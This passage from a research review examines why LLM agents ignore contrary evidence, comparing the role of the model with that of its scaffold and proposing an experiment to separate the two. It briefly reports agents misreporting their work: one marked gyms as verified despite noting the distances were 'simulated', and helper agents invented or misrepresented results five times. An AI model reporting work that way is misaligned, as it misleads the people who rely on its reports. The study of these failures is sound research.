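The counts are also somewhat uncertain. One passage in the paper's appendix gives revision rates of only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, without explaining the difference. Three experts who reviewed Claude's labels on 25 runs agreed with 95.7% of them, but agreeing with an existing label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

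### What a share of variance means

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in task success to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. Adding the model's knowledge brings its total share to 45.2%. To get these figures, they asked each model separate questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then fitted a statistical model that predicted task success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions.

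These are shares of the variation in success, not in how often agents ignored evidence. The researchers coded only ReAct runs for ignored evidence, so they could not compare the two scaffolds on it. Two experts annotated 773 runs from both scaffolds by hand, and most of the behaviors they counted differed more between models than between scaffolds. Planning statements were among the exceptions, with 240 from Claude using ReAct and 34 from Claude using structured tool calls.

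A share of variance also depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, and switching scaffolds changes both models' scores by the same amount. If the models differ by $d_M$ points and the scaffolds by $d_S$, the model's share is

$$\frac{d_M^2}{d_M^2 + d_S^2}.$$

| Gap between models | Gap between scaffolds | Model's share | Scaffold's share |
|---|---|---|---|
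| 40 points | 4 points | 99% | 1% |
| 40 points | 30 points | 64% | 36% |
| 10 points | 30 points | 10% | 90% |

The first two rows could describe the same pair of models. The scaffold's share rises from 1% to 36% only because somebody tested a more unusual scaffold.

The April study was close to the first row. Its versions of GPT-4o and Claude came out more than a year apart, while its two scaffolds used the same tools and almost the same loop. Scaffolds that differ more can have a large effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold raised one model's score by 11.0 points out of 100, whereas changing the model inside a fixed scaffold changed the score by 5 or 6 points.

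Other comparisons suggest that the model matters more. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyzes 166 runs of coding agents. Among models tested in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds tested with at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. Across all 166 runs, the figures were 53%, 38% and 9%, but many of those models and scaffolds appeared only once, so their effects could not be reliably separated.

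Researchers or vendors wrote the scaffolds in the April study, so its 1.5% figure doesn't measure how much self-built scaffolds matter. If every agent writes its own scaffold, better models will usually have better scaffolds, and even with more data we couldn't separate the two effects unless the models also swapped scaffolds.

One of the April study's own experiments suggests that earlier work can matter much more than 1.5%. The researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from a previous run, and the agents could not tell that they hadn't taken those steps themselves. When the replay covered nearly all of a failed run, agents identified ions and molecules correctly at most 12% of the time, on tasks where they normally succeeded 20% to 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that mistaken reasoning strongly anchors an agent. Some of these runs may have been impossible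 to complete successfully, though, because the replay also repeated the experiments, which use up a limited sample in the ion tasks.

### Contrary evidence in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems for evidence that contradicted the agents' mistake. In 68 of the runs (72%), such evidence appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

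Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

Because the researchers examined only failures, these numbers make agents look worse than they are, much as counting only completed games can make ARC-AGI-3 agents look better. In a hypothetical 100 runs that contained contrary evidence, agents might act on it in 60 and succeed in 55 of those. If the other 40 runs all failed, agents would have acted on the evidence in only five of the 45 failures, or 11%, close to the 10% the researchers found.

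A language model also did all the labeling, and the researchers don't report checking how often people would agree with its labels. Still, these agents were not using code they had written for themselves in earlier tasks, so self-built scaffolds can't explain why they ignored the information available to them.

### A belief that forms before the result arrives

An agent may read a result and still believe what it expected to see. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this belief inertia in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, their study of agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent there might see a knife on a table and then go off to look for one.

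They measured belief by stopping the agent and asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key is in a box. Before a model answers, it gives each possible answer a score $\ell$. The strength of the belief is

$$\beta = (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{with history}} - (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{without history}}.$$

The second term removes any general tendency the model has to answer yes or no to that question. A positive $\beta$ means that what has happened so far makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

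The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked a result and asked the question at three points. Before the agent acted, it had no strong belief. After acting but before seeing the result, it had a strong, false belief about what had happened. Seeing the result weakened that belief slightly, but on average the belief stayed false.

The researchers chose cases in which the agent had overlooked the result, so a false belief at the end is not surprising. The timing is more informative because it suggests that the agent had formed its expectation before there was anything to observe. When the researchers told agents the true state of the environment, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded more often. But an ordinary reminder might have helped for the same reason, so the improvement doesn't show that belief inertia caused every failure.

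The researchers also tried a routine in which the agent writes down what it expects, compares this with what it sees, and updates a written summary of its beliefs. Adding the routine to DeepSeek V3.2's prompt raised success by 0.7 to 3.1 points when the model already used ReAct, and by 4.3 to 8.0 points when it had been acting without written reasoning. Training a much smaller model to follow the routine raised its success on one set of unfamiliar tasks from 13.7% to 45.3%. Training mostly produced larger gains than prompting, but the models were different, so we can't conclude that training is the better remedy.

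### Settling for part of a rule

The agents in Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026) face a problem closer to maintaining a world model. In each of 256 episodes, an agent chooses among four actions, and a hidden rule determines which is best. For example, the rule might depend on three of the numbers the agent can see. The agent may test as many cases of its own as it likes. Partway through, without warning, one of the relevant numbers stops mattering, a new one replaces it, and another starts to have the opposite effect.

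Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol scored highest of the eight models, with 67.3 and 61.9 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. Among the six models that had learned something useful, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points right after the change and never fully recovered.

The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change. In 36.3% of the episodes where the two answers could be compared, the agent gave identical descriptions. Agents usually named factors that mattered but left others out, and an agent that has never noticed a factor can't notice when it changes. Agents were also worse at recognizing that a known factor had reversed than at recognizing that one factor had replaced another. So agents can settle on an incomplete theory and keep it too long even when they write no code.

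The surrounding software still affected the results. By default, it removed completed cases from the agent's context and kept only the scores. Leaving those cases visible raised the average score by 9.4 points. Requiring agents to test more increased the number of tests by more than half but lowered the average score by 2.0 points, probably because the extra tests were not very informative. A self-written parser or summary that discards past cases could therefore hurt performance substantially, even if the agent keeps testing.

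### The range of ideas a model starts with

An agent's ideas can also be narrow before it has collected any evidence. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the puzzles and background from recent scientific papers and asked them for hypotheses. They then invited the papers' authors to rate the ideas and received usable ratings from 5,259 scientists.

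The researchers used a separate program to count null hypotheses, such as "A has no effect on B". Only 0.8% of papers included one, but every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper included one, no model proposed one. Agents that could search the web rarely proposed them either.

An agent with the same tendency to propose few null hypotheses might seldom consider that a key, a lever or a line of its own code has no effect. Bao and colleagues suspect that the tendency comes from the scientific literature, where papers reporting an effect are much easier to publish. Their explanation fits the finding that models without the later training that makes them helpful assistants did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

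But models that reason before answering gave hypotheses about as varied as the scientists', while models that don't gave hypotheses that resembled one another. The comparison on null hypotheses may also be slightly unfair to the models, because the scientists' hypotheses came from finished papers and some authors may have revised theirs after seeing the results.

### How the two causes combine

Even without self-built scaffolds, agents neglect evidence, so the model is partly to blame. Scaffolds may also contribute. With the same model, adding a file editor made agents less likely to use solutions they had come across. On ARC-AGI-3, however, switching to a stronger model raised scores more than any change in how the agent recorded its theory did.

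Neither the scaffold nor the model inevitably leads agents to neglect evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which reports two case studies, agents started with claims that would have been easy to promote and dropped them in favor of negative results. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five. Its instructions had told it to check their work, so the scaffold was partly responsible. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes five agents that received a partly misleading hint about a physics problem. All five rejected the false part based on the evidence, though one later defended its answer with physics that its own data contradicted.

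The two causes can also make each other worse. Suppose an agent believes a false rule and has a fixed chance of dropping it each time it sees a contrary result. It would normally see eight such results during a task, but its own move checker blocks most of the actions that would produce them. If the results act independently, the chance that the agent still believes the rule at the end is as follows.

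| Contrary results the agent sees | Drops the rule 25% of the time | Drops the rule 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 6% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The same checker raises the chance of staying wrong by 46 percentage points for an agent that rarely revises its conclusions, but by only 6 for one that revises them more often. If the checker blocks every contrary result, however, a better model has no advantage unless it questions the checker.

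A model that seldom revises its beliefs will probably seldom revise its code too. A mistake in the code then remains after the conversation that produced it has ended. The model caused the error and the scaffold made it last, so neither is solely to blame. We can still ask how much results would improve if we changed only one of them.

### An experiment that would separate them

To test whether the scaffold or the model is to blame, researchers could have many copies of one model play the same unfamiliar game until each has written a working parser and world model. They would then start new sessions with the same model and give it the full log of one copy's earlier play. Some sessions would also include the code that copy wrote, some would include a different copy's code, and some would include no code. The earlier conversation would have to be removed from every session, since the agent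 could still see its old code there.

The researchers would then plant an anomaly, such as a door that opens when every copy's program predicts it will stay shut. The raw screen would show the door opening in every session, so every agent would have the evidence. The main measure would be the share of sessions in which the agent investigates the door within, say, 20 actions. These invented numbers show how the possible results would differ.

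| Main influence | No code | Another copy's code | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's habits | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Having any code | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Attachment to its own code | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Code that makes mismatches easier to see | 30% | 60% | 60% |

Each group would need about 160 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 45%. The other copy's program should predict past screens about as well as the agent's own, or the experiment would partly be comparing good code with bad. Experimenters should tell the agent who wrote the code in some sessions but not in others, because a model may trust a program simply because it is told that it wrote it. Repeating the experiment with a second model would show whether the code harms a model more when that model revises less.

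This design would not properly test a move checker, because a checker can prevent the anomaly from happening. To test one, the researchers could change the game so that a forbidden move becomes useful, then count the turns before the agent tries it.

No one seems to have run this full experiment, but researchers have done parts of it. *InquiTree* (2026) plants plausible but false results in simulated scientific projects and counts how often agents immediately repeat the study. When the researchers showed models the same results outside a project and asked whether they were valid, many models did no better than chance. Agents working within a project sometimes did even worse. The two measures aren't quite the same, since an agent may doubt a result without immediately repeating the study. The agents also had no self-written code to remove or exchange.

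Other researchers have exchanged scaffolds without planting anything. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a system built scaffolds for several models that work on software security. Gemma-4-31B's success rate rose by 32.2 percentage points with the scaffold built for it and by 24.5 with one built for another model. A scaffold built for one model can also fail to help others, or hurt them. *VERSE* (2026) found almost no average benefit when ten scaffolds for software tasks moved to a new model, although in *Harness^2* (2026) a scaffold refined for one Gemini model helped all three other models that received it. These mixed results are a good reason to exchange code between copies of the same model. If an agent did worse with a different model's code, we couldn't tell whether the code had limited what the agent explored or was just hard for it to use.
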